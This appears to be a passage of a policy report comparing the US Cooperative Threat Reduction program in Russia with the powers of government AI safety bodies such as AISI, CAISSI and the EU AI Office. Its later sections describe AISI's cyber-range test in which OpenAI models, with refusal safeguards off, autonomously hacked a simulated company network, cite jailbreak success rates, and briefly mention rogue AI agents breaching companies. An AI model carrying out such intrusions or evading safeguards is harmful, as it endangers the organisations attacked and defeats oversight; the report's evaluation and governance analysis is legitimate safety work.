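By 31 May 2013, the CTR program had helped take 7,616 nuclear warheads out of service and destroy 926 intercontinental missiles. The figures come from DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), which covers the period up to 17 days before the umbrella agreement with Russia expired. DTRA compared the results with what the former Soviet Union and Albania had in about 1994, and with its own targets for 2018:

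| | Stock in about 1994 | Done by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile missile launchers destroyed | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles destroyed | 906 | 906 | 906 |
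| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Submarine launch tubes eliminated | 728 | 492 | 612 |
| Submarine missiles eliminated | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes sealed | 194 | 194 | 194 |
| Chemical agent destroyed (metric tons) | 39,986 | 4,127.8 | 5,476.6 |

A deactivated warhead is no longer on a missile, submarine or bomber, but it may still exist. Russia took its warheads apart itself, and the umbrella agreement gave Americans no right to watch. The figures for missiles and launchers are more reliable because START I required both countries to destroy them in ways the other could check. But these rows overlap, so adding them together would count the same weapons more than once. One submarine counts once as a submarine, about 15 times as launch tubes and again as missiles.

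The chemical target covered only about 14% of the original stock. It almost exactly equaled Albania's small stockpile plus the nerve agent that Russia planned to destroy at one plant, Shchuch'ye.

Besides the weapons destroyed, DTRA counted transport and security work. The program had supported 616 train shipments of nuclear weapons, improved security at 24 weapons storage sites and secured 47 biological laboratories.

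The scorecard does not include costs. *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program* (Dvorkin, 2015) cites American records that put total aid to Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus at $8.79 billion between 1991 and 2012. Dvorkin is a retired Russian major general who studies international security. The Moscow Times (2012) reported a Russian Foreign Ministry estimate that about $5 billion had gone to Russia. Dividing these sums by the number of warheads would give a misleading cost per warhead, because the money also paid for chemical plants, guarded stores and scientists' salaries.

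### Would the weapons have gone anyway?

Some critics thought the money should not come from the defense budget. Spring (1995), in *The Defense Budget for Defense*, argued that defense money should strengthen American forces and that Nunn-Lugar's share should go to the B-2 bomber. In the mid-1990s the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the more serious charge that the aid had eased the Russian military's money problems, which freed funds for the war in Chechnya and for modernizing Russian forces.

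That argument depends on what Russia would have done without the aid. If Russia would have paid to destroy the weapons itself, each American dollar freed a Russian dollar for something else. If it would have left the missiles where they were, the aid paid for destruction that would not otherwise have happened and freed very little Russian money.

Russia would probably have destroyed many of the missiles eventually. It had already accepted the limits in START I. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* points out that much of the program's work implemented that treaty. Dvorkin adds that the program destroyed only missiles near the end of their extended service lives. He was answering Russians who called the program a scheme to disarm their country, but his point also supports the American critics.

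But "eventually" could have meant a long wait. When money was short, a treaty deadline did little to get Russia's chemical weapons destroyed. According to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2006), Russia declared about 40,000 metric tons in 1998 and had destroyed only about 3% by March 2006. The treaty deadline was 2007, with a possible extension to 2012.

The deadline also encouraged Russia to start with the weapons that were hardest to steal. GAO found that Russia wanted to destroy its large munitions first because this was the fastest way to meet the treaty's targets. The plant that the United States was paying for at Shchuch'ye would destroy smaller munitions, including nearly two million artillery shells, which were much easier to carry off than missile warheads. The United States was therefore paying to reduce a risk that the treaty timetable would have left until later.

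The case for the aid is even stronger for the storage sites and warhead trains. START I limited missiles, bombers and launchers, but it did not require better fences around warhead stores. Russia might have paid for some of this security itself, but no treaty obliged it to, and it could barely pay its weapons experts at the time.

Supporters also point to Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which gave up all their nuclear weapons. By April 1997, the three countries had sent more than 3,300 strategic warheads to Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda*. That equals about 43% of the warheads on the 2013 scorecard. The aid was only part of the reason, since Russian reactor fuel probably did more to persuade Ukraine. But the aid helped all three governments pay for work they could not easily afford.

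Some members of Congress wanted to make the aid depend on Russia's military and foreign policy. Their opponents replied that Russia would refuse the aid, keep its weapons and continue the same policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2003). The House debated such conditions for the 1997 budget, but they did not become law.

The critics' argument became stronger as Russia grew richer. In late 2012 a Russian defense ministry source estimated that the government would need $300 million to $400 million a year to replace the American aid, according to a news digest from the Belfer Center at Harvard. Officials were already looking for the money, which suggests they meant to continue much of the work. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017, four years after taking over the cost.

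So the program probably affected when Russia's weapons were eliminated more than whether they were. That timing still matters a great deal if the danger is theft, because a warhead in a poorly guarded store was far more dangerous in 1995, when its guards might be unpaid, than it would have been in 2010.

### The rocket-fuel plant near Krasnoyarsk

Two projects in Russia failed outright. Together they cost about $195 million, a little over 2% of Dvorkin's total. The first was a plant near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, for disposing of heptyl, the toxic missile fuel that Ukraine also had to deal with.

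In 1993, Russia asked for help disposing of 30,000 metric tons of heptyl, a missile fuel, and 123,000 metric tons of oxidizer. Russian officials said their tanks were full, which made it hard to empty more missiles. The Pentagon first offered mobile incinerators, but in 1994 it decided to hire a company to build a plant that would turn the fuel into commercial chemicals. The heptyl plant was almost ready to open in early 2002 when American officials learned that hardly any heptyl was left because Russia had used it to launch satellites.

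The DoD Office of the Inspector General's audit *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002) explains how this happened. Russia launched very few commercial rockets in the early 1990s. When business picked up in 1996, it began reprocessing missile fuel for its Proton rockets. From 1995 to June 2002 it launched 102 rockets that ran on heptyl, using about 12,500 metric tons, and it may have burned much more in engine tests.

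In December 1992, Russian officials told the Pentagon that they planned to use some of the missile fuel in space rockets, though they expected to need only about 3,000 metric tons. In September 1993, the United States agreed to let Russia into the commercial launch market. Yet DTRA's project plans never listed the possibility that Russia would use the fuel for launches as a risk.

The written agreement did not require Russia to deliver any fuel and gave the United States no remedy if none arrived. By 2002 DTRA's partner was the Russian space agency, but the fuel belonged to the defense ministry, which was selling it to a rocket manufacturer. The space agency's project manager said he found out only in December 2001. He put 75% of the blame for not telling the Americans sooner on the defense ministry and 25% on his own agency.

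American officials could have discovered the problem by measuring the fuel in the ministry's tanks, but they had no right to do so and had never asked for it. They could inspect the containers the United States had supplied, but the inspectors checked serial numbers and relied on Russian officials to tell them what was inside. They did not have the equipment or training to open the containers safely, and DTRA carried out no inspections between June 1999 and the audit.

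By July 2002 the United States had spent $95.5 million on the heptyl plant and on designs for an oxidizer plant that was never built. Railcars, containers and transport cost at least another $41.7 million, although they helped Russia move fuel away from its missiles. Maintaining and guarding the idle plant cost more than $197,000 a month. In February 2003 the Pentagon decided to take it apart and salvage the equipment.

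This case supports the critics in the argument over what Russia would have done alone. Once there was a buyer for the fuel, Russia got rid of it without the American plant. But there was no similar market for missile silos or the reactor compartments of old submarines.

### The solid-fuel plant at Votkinsk

The other failed project was a plant for burning the solid fuel from 916 missile motors. In April 1997 the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin a $52.4 million contract to build it in Perm, near the Ural Mountains. Residents objected on environmental grounds, so in February 1998 the two governments moved the project to Votkinsk, in the neighboring Udmurt Republic, where people also protested.

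According to the DoD Office of the Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2003), the experts who reviewed the company's proposal in 1997 had warned that Russian environmental permits could take longer and cost more than the company expected. Yet GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) found that project managers did not list the land as a risk until April 2002. That July, Russian space officials promised that it would be available by September. In January 2003, they wrote that the regional government had refused.

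The United States had by then spent $99.7 million, mostly on designing a plant that was never built. The agreement did not mention the plant or make Russia responsible for finding a site. The Pentagon had also signed a single contract for both design and construction, with no set point at which to stop if the plant did not get its permit. It then expected to spend $44.9 million on temporary missile storage and on improving Russia's own facilities for burning motors.

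The 1997 reviewers had worried more about the technology, because nobody had used closed burning on such large motors at this scale. DTRA's researchers might have helped with that problem, but they could do nothing about a land permit. At Krasnoyarsk, too, the technology was ready, but the fuel was missing. Better research would not have made either failure less likely.

### The store at Mayak

The project at Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals, did produce a working building, a secure store for plutonium and uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. The United States completed it in December 2003 for about $335 million and spent another $69 million on containers.

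Two problems remained. Russia had not promised to fill the store, and the United States had no agreed way to check what went inside.

The store had room for 25,344 containers. In 2003 Russia said it would put in 25 metric tons of plutonium, enough for only 6,250 containers, and had other plans for its surplus uranium. The Pentagon had made much the same mistake as at Krasnoyarsk. According to the DoD Office of the Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Construction Projects* (2003), the Pentagon had signed its agreement with Russia's atomic energy ministry, although nearly 40% of the intended material belonged to the defense ministry.

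The United States was also partly responsible for the lack of uranium. In 1993 it had agreed to buy uranium from Russian warheads, diluted into reactor fuel, so one American program was buying material that another had built a store to hold. Selling the uranium for fuel was probably better for security, but it left much of the store unused. The Pentagon had bought 6,240 containers for a second wing that it never built, and was keeping them in Barstow, California.

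The access problem was more serious. The United States wanted to confirm that the material came from weapons, that it was secure and that Russia would not put it back into weapons. By August 1999, after seven rounds of talks, the two sides had agreed on procedures for the last two. They never agreed on how to confirm that the material came from weapons, because doing so would have let Americans learn something about the warheads. By July 2003 they had held 17 rounds without signing an agreement.

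GAO had raised this problem as early as 1994. Congress then told the Pentagon not to spend more on the store until the two countries had an agreement that included "the principle of transparency". The defense secretary reported in August 1999 that they had one, and construction went ahead without detailed transparency measures. The Pentagon had its best chance to insist on access before the store was built. Once it was nearly complete, Russian officials said there was no longer any need to change the agreement.

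### The chemical weapons plant at Shchuch'ye

The chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye, in western Siberia, was late and expensive, but it worked. GAO reported in 2006 that the estimated cost had risen from about $750 million to more than $1 billion, and that the planned opening had moved from 2006 to 2009.

Congress caused the first delay by freezing the funding for two years, which pushed the start of construction from March 2001 to March 2003. It then attached conditions, including a Russian commitment to spend at least $25 million a year on destroying chemical weapons. Russian regulators were also slow, and by June 2003 had approved only 13 of the 38 sets of plans.

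Construction problems caused later delays. A major Russian subcontractor went bankrupt, and the bids to finish the main destruction building were either incomplete or far too high. Waiting for an acceptable bid cost more than $3 million a month. In February 2006 the plant was about 40% complete, when it should have been more than 52% complete. Parsons, the American contractor, kept such poor cost records that its reports over five months left out almost $29 million of spending.

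The plant opened in 2009. Nearly all of the 4,127.8 metric tons on the 2013 scorecard must have come from there, because Albania's stockpile was tiny. Russia had declared the shells under a treaty and had to report on them to international inspectors, which it did not have to do for the fuel at Krasnoyarsk. It therefore could not argue over whether it still had the shells or needed to destroy them.

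### New rules after the failures

From 1998 until July 2003, the Pentagon left several posts empty in the office that was supposed to oversee the projects. The Pentagon's policy staff tried to supervise the projects instead, but their director told GAO that they lacked the technical knowledge and did not understand the Pentagon's purchasing rules.

It also changed how it dealt with partner governments. In July 2002, American and Russian officials began regular reviews of projects that relied on unwritten promises. From 2003, a joint plan for each project set out what each government had to provide, and either could stop work if the other failed to do so. At Shchuch'ye, the Pentagon halted new construction from March to June 2004, until Russia stopped insisting on unnecessary changes to a boiler house.

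DTRA began dividing projects into three phases, usually development, execution and maintenance. A senior official had to approve each move to the next phase, based on conditions the project's managers had written in advance. The Pentagon also changed the terms for burning solid rocket fuel so that it would pay Russia only after Russia had done the work. The inspector general, drawing on a new law, recommended that the Pentagon obtain every design approval before committing more than 40% of a project's expected cost.

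Of the 30 officials GAO interviewed, 24 said that the new system had improved the work, though they were judging their own program. American teams also made 165 trips to partner countries in 2004, up from 70 in fiscal 2001. But GAO found that by June 2005 the Pentagon had completed 77 projects without formally reviewing any of them afterward, although GAO had recommended such reviews in 2001. The Pentagon agreed to start conducting them.

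Part of the trouble was on the Russian side. Dvorkin recalls that Ukraine had put one former rocket commander in charge of everything from customs to contractors, while in Russia several ministries shared each project and applied their own rules. Russia drafted a plan to give each project a single manager but dropped it because no ministry wanted to lose a source of money.

With clearer agreements, the Pentagon could find out earlier that a project was in trouble. But GAO acknowledged that such agreements could not stop a partner government from changing its mind.

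### Russia's departure

In October 2012, Russia announced that it would not renew the umbrella agreement on the existing terms. American officials had spent months trying to extend it, and Lugar had gone to Moscow with a delegation. A Russian diplomatic source told TASS, the state news agency, that the agreement was "discriminatory" and did not reflect how much Russia had changed since the 1990s.

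Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that Russia now had far more money and wanted to work with the United States as an equal. RIA Novosti's *Russia Walks Out of Nunn-Lugar Agreement* reported that Russian officials had also stressed the need to protect state secrets. VOA's *Russia Will Not Renew Arms Deal With US* (2012) reported that the Foreign Ministry asked for a more modern legal framework.

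Russia's stated reasons are believable, though governments do not always give their real reasons during a negotiation. In 1999, Russia already disliked the agreement's terms, but several ministries needed the American money badly enough to save it. By 2012, Russia could pay for the work itself, so its officials had less reason to accept those terms. Dvorkin writes that some senior Russians had long found it humiliating to let American specialists into military sites.

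Russia was still open to some cooperation. It proposed an equal partnership that could also help other countries secure dangerous materials. The plan that the United States and Russia negotiated in September 2013 to remove Syria's chemical weapons was fairly close to this idea.

The old agreement expired in June 2013. Under its replacement, the two countries could keep working together to protect nuclear material, but Russia took over the destruction of its missiles and chemical weapons. DTRA had not yet met its own targets, which were to destroy another 362 intercontinental missiles and seven submarines across all the partner countries by 2018.

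Most of the remaining cooperation soon ended. Relations collapsed after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and according to Dvorkin, a decision at the end of that year ended the program completely. Congress then barred new CTR spending in Russia unless a law specifically allowed it. The International Science and Technology Center, which had involved more than 70,000 former weapons scientists in its work over 20 years, moved from Moscow to Kazakhstan's capital.

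Russia therefore left in two stages. In 2012 and 2013 it gave up the aid because it could afford to and wanted better terms. In 2014 the political crisis ended work that both governments had wanted a year earlier. The safeguards the Pentagon introduced after Krasnoyarsk did not help in either case, because they protected only individual projects, all of which depended on the relationship between the two governments.

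### Biological work and the laboratory allegations

The program had already begun to move beyond the former Soviet Union. A 2008 law let it expand into the Middle East and Asia, and after 2009 its biological branch worked mainly in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. In the former Soviet Union, the branch had mostly secured old weapons facilities and found peaceful work for their scientists, but in its new partner countries it focused on helping laboratories identify dangerous diseases in both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

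The National Academies point out that the old scorecard was a poor measure of this work. DTRA could count the laboratories it had secured, but not the outbreaks its partners caught early. In Sierra Leone, for example, the program was already supporting tests for Lassa fever at a hospital in Kenema. When Ebola arrived in 2014, the staff adapted the equipment to test for it, and the program then took the method to Liberia. This was useful, but nobody can count the infections it prevented the way they can count destroyed submarines.

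Biological laboratories are also easier to misrepresent than missile silos. A laboratory that diagnoses dangerous diseases has to keep dangerous germs, and many of its skills and tools could also help a weapons program.

The United States paid for a public health laboratory in Tbilisi, Georgia, that is named after Lugar. In October 2018, Russia's defense ministry suggested that Americans were using it for secret biological weapons research. The ministry cited documents from Igor Giorgadze, a former Georgian security minister, and pointed to the deaths of 73 people who had taken an experimental drug. The Pentagon denied the claim, and Georgian officials said the patients had been seriously ill and in treatment for hepatitis C. In November, Georgia let experts from more than a dozen countries visit the laboratory, but Russia declined to take part. The experts reported that the laboratory's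 work was consistent with peaceful purposes.

In March 2022, shortly after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. It produced contracts with the Pentagon, lists of germs and a Ukrainian order to destroy samples. The documents showed that the laboratories had American support and held dangerous germs, which neither Washington nor Kyiv denied, but not that anyone was making a weapon. The World Health Organization said it had advised Ukraine to destroy its most dangerous samples so that the fighting could not release them.

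Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine. But the UN had no mandate to investigate. In September 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention discussed the accusations at Russia's request but reached no agreement. In November the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an inquiry. Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

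Russia has not published convincing evidence for either accusation. The foreign visit to Tbilisi is the best independent evidence against the accusation about Georgia. But there is no international inspectorate for biological weapons, so no standing body could examine the laboratories and settle the argument, the way chemical weapons inspectors could aboard the *Cape Ray*.

The program's place in a defense agency probably made the accusations easier to believe. At a 2017 National Academies symposium, participants noted that some projects stall because the program's name makes the partner country think the United States has labeled it a threat. They suggested "cooperative risk management" as a better name in such cases. A civilian health agency might arouse less suspicion, but it would have less experience with people who once made weapons.

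### New priorities in 2025 and 2026

More recently, the pressure on CTR has come from Washington. The proposed budget cut and the call for allies to carry more of the burden both stemmed from the administration's 2026 defense strategy.

Sharing the cost with other countries has worked before. In 2002 the Group of Eight, a club of large industrial countries that then included Russia, agreed to raise $20 billion for nonproliferation projects. By April 2006, foreign governments, including the United States, had committed almost $2 billion to destroying Russia's chemical weapons. But the United States was still contributing heavily to the program when it asked others to join. In 2026 it was proposing to pay less, and some of its partners, such as Moldova and Cameroon, could not easily make up the difference.

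Governments may also be less willing to consent to a smaller program. A government that receives one training course and a few detectors has much less reason to accept American terms on liability, taxes and audits than one that receives hundreds of millions of dollars.

CTR lasted in Russia only as long as both governments wanted it. Some of its results depended less on that consent than others. In 2014, Russia could not easily restore a submarine that workers had cut up in 1999. But a guarded store or a disease laboratory needs staff, repairs and money every year, so its value can disappear after the Americans leave. Much of CTR's current work is of this second kind.

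## What can government AI safety bodies do beyond research and testing?

DTRA could destroy missiles in Russia only while Russia agreed to it. Most government AI safety bodies depend on AI companies in much the same way, because they can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. The powers that a government body might have over AI fall into five levels:

| Level | What the body can do | Nearest equivalent at DTRA |
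|---|---|---|
| Research | Study AI and its risks, using whatever it can build, buy or download | Studies of weapons effects |
| Testing by agreement | Examine a model that a company chooses to share | Site surveys in a partner country |
| Compelled information | Demand documents or access to a model, with a penalty for refusal | Treaty inspections, though DTRA cannot punish a refusal |
| Stopping a model | Make a company delay, restrict or withdraw a model | None |
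| Direct action | Work on the systems, copies or sites themselves, with the owner's consent or a legal right to enter | Dismantling missiles |

When a government stops a model, the company still has to switch it off or change it. In direct action, government staff or contractors work on the system themselves, so it comes closest to what DTRA does under CTR. An agency can have one of these powers without the others. For example, police with a warrant can seize a computer without knowing how to test the model on it.

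### The UK institute and the US center

The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. The founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, stated that the institute would not be a regulator. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI still described itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 of the most advanced AI systems in about two years.

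AISI gets early access to models through agreements with their developers. The government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but neither is legally binding. AISI could not fine a company that stopped sharing its models, though the company might be embarrassed.

AISI's specialists have also done a little work on real systems. In early 2026, they and specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, joined weekly sessions that used advanced AI models to search the government's public code for security flaws. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran the sessions, which DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes. This was direct action by consent, but another body led it and the code belonged to the government, so it gave AISI no power over a company.

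The US AI Safety Institute began in 2023 as part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. It was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies have not followed the order.

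President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to require companies to report their safety tests of very large AI models to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The current American system is voluntary. Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, told national security agencies to build a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days of access before they share the models with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

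The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the government can catch a mistake when one official both sets the standard and applies it. It proposes that independent research centers already working for the Defense Department assess the standards, while federal agencies keep the final decision. That might make the judgments more reliable, but it would not require any company to submit a model.

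*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the testing framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check what the AI companies had agreed to.

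CAISSI has a role in this testing, but it has moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that three of the center's senior officials would answer to the White House science and cyber directors. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, center staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes the center as tiny and says it has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research.

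The move may get test results to senior officials faster. But it gives the center no new legal power over AI companies, and it could make the findings easier to suppress.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. The EU AI Act of 2024 makes the Commission the only enforcer of its rules for general-purpose models, the kind that can do many different tasks, and the Commission works through this office. Companies have had to follow those rules since 2 August 2025. The enforcement powers took effect a year later, on 2 August 2026:

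- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information from a model's developer.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
- Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to follow the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
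- Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act calls most of these steps "requests", but the Commission can fine a company for refusing, so they are close to orders. DTRA had no such power at Krasnoyarsk, where it could not look inside the Russian fuel tanks or penalize anyone for selling the fuel.

The EU AI Act has several gaps. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act does not cover AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes. It also applies mainly to models that companies offer in the EU, so the EU's AI Office has little power over a model that an American company uses only internally in the United States.

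The articles on general-purpose models also give the office no right to enter a data center and shut a model down. This matters most once a company has published a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. The office could make the company take the file off its website, but that would not delete the copies others had downloaded.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI's December 2026 report on three OpenAI models shows that a body can learn a lot by agreement but can then do little with the result. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can break into them without human help. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that this 32-step attack would take human experts 20 hours.

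The new range, Zero Energy, represented a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The builders of The Last Ones had left a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy had stronger defenses and no deliberate way in. The figures in this table come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*:

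| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the results a rapid advance since April.

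The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security staff were watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The models still had no passwords, but they started in a position like that of an attacker with a foothold inside the company. The network was also smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or real users.

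The test shows that GPT-6.2 Astra has the skill to find its own way through a well-built network, but it doesn't measure how often someone with the public version could break into a defended company. AISI regards the result as a minimum because the models might have achieved more with a better setup.

OpenAI was in the best position to act on this finding. AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra ended on 13 November after four days, according to Constantin, and OpenAI launched the model on 17 November. The company told The Guardian that it had tightened safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and added checks on people who wanted broader access. AISI published its results on 1 December, two weeks after the launch.

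OpenAI also set the danger threshold in this case. It rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating and released the model with restrictions. AISI's results supported the rating, but OpenAI decided what to do about it.

The safety of the public version depends heavily on those restrictions. OpenAI ran its own tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in 12 still got through. AISI ran its test with the safeguards off, so it did not measure how often the model refuses such requests.

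The NCSC could warn potential victims. On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organizations that their risks had changed. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and fix known flaws within hours, though companies were free to ignore this advice.

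Restricting GPT-6.2 Astra would not have stopped attackers from using other models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks the NCSC had seen since September used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and exploited weaknesses that were already well known.

AISI could inform ministers, publish the results and build a harder range, but it could not have delayed the launch. The EU AI Office could have demanded its own access and, if it confirmed the concerns, asked OpenAI to restrict the model in Europe. But it would have needed time to evaluate the model with its safeguards on, and the launch came only four days after AISI's test ended.

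### Agencies that already have stronger powers

Several older agencies have legal powers that the UK and US safety bodies lack, though lawmakers created most of those powers to address other problems.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems or stop using a product. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, used this power in 2017 to make agencies remove antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. CISA could presumably do the same with an AI model, but only inside the government. It can also subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable equipment in critical infrastructure.

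Police can go further and remove software from computers without the owners' consent if a judge approves. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI, acting under court warrants, had deleted a spying program used by hackers working for China from more than 4,000 American computers. However, the program was ordinary malware, and the warrants concerned crimes that had already happened.

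A privacy regulator has stopped an AI service before. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it after changing its privacy practices. The regulator had no special powers over AI, and its objections did not concern catastrophic risks.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, has used its powers to investigate leading AI developers this year. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News (2026) in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar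 demands to people at other AI companies, according to Axios (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The FTC, a consumer regulator, can demand safety documents that CAISI can only request, even though CAISI has the specialist staff. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. But its investigators must be looking into a possible consumer protection violation, and a developer can build a model that is very good at hacking without deceiving anyone.

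The FTC can also get models deleted through settlements. In 2021 it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures. Everalbum deleted the models itself, so this counts as stopping a model and not as direct action. Everalbum was also a small company with an older kind of AI, and persuading a court to order the deletion of a leading general-purpose model would be far harder.

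American states have some powers too. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law makes developers disclose information, but it gives the state no general power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

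### Proposals in Congress

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

The bill would make testing, now done by agreement, a legal duty. Developers would have to hand over whatever the program required, which could include a model's code and weights. The department would use the test results to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and Congress would later decide whether to create it. Failing a test would not automatically keep a model off the market.

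Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it in Congress. The draft would not require model evaluators to be licensed, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

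There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because without one, officials could use safety as an excuse to punish a company they disliked, and a developer that had spent heavily on a model would have nowhere to appeal. But it would be difficult to prove that a catastrophe was "imminent". Judging by the Zero Energy results, a government lawyer could have shown that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a hardened network. Showing that catastrophe was about to follow would have been much harder, since AISI had turned off the safeguards and nobody was defending the network.

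That standard suits a model that is already causing serious damage, but it would probably do little about one that is only capable of causing it, which is the usual situation before a release. The European rules set a lower threshold. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, without first going to court, once an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

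Neither proposal would give an American safety body staff who could secure or disable a model themselves. Of the three safety bodies in the table below, only AISI has come close to acting directly, by helping with the government's own code. The police can act on private systems, but they have little expertise in testing advanced models.

| Body | Research | Testing by agreement | Compelled information | Stopping a model | Direct action |
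|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes | None | None | Help with government code only |
| US center (CAISSI) | Yes, but no longer publishes it | Yes | None | None | None |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the EU market | None |
| NSA, under Order 14409 | Classified | Yes | None | None | None |
| UK cyber agency (NCSC) | Yes | Advises AISI | None | None | Helps victims who ask |
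| US cyber agency (CISA) | Yes | Possible | Narrow subpoenas | Only inside civilian federal agencies | With the owner's consent |
| Federal Trade Commission | Industry studies | None | Yes, in consumer cases | Through a court or settlement | None |
| FBI | Limited | None | Yes, in criminal cases | None | Yes, with a warrant |

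## What would fieldwork against AI risks consist of?

AI safety bodies do almost no fieldwork today, so the five operations in this table are mostly proposals. Each corresponds to work that DTRA and other agencies did on Soviet weapons or in later emergencies.

| AI operation | Nearest counterpart | What the team would work on | Who owns it |
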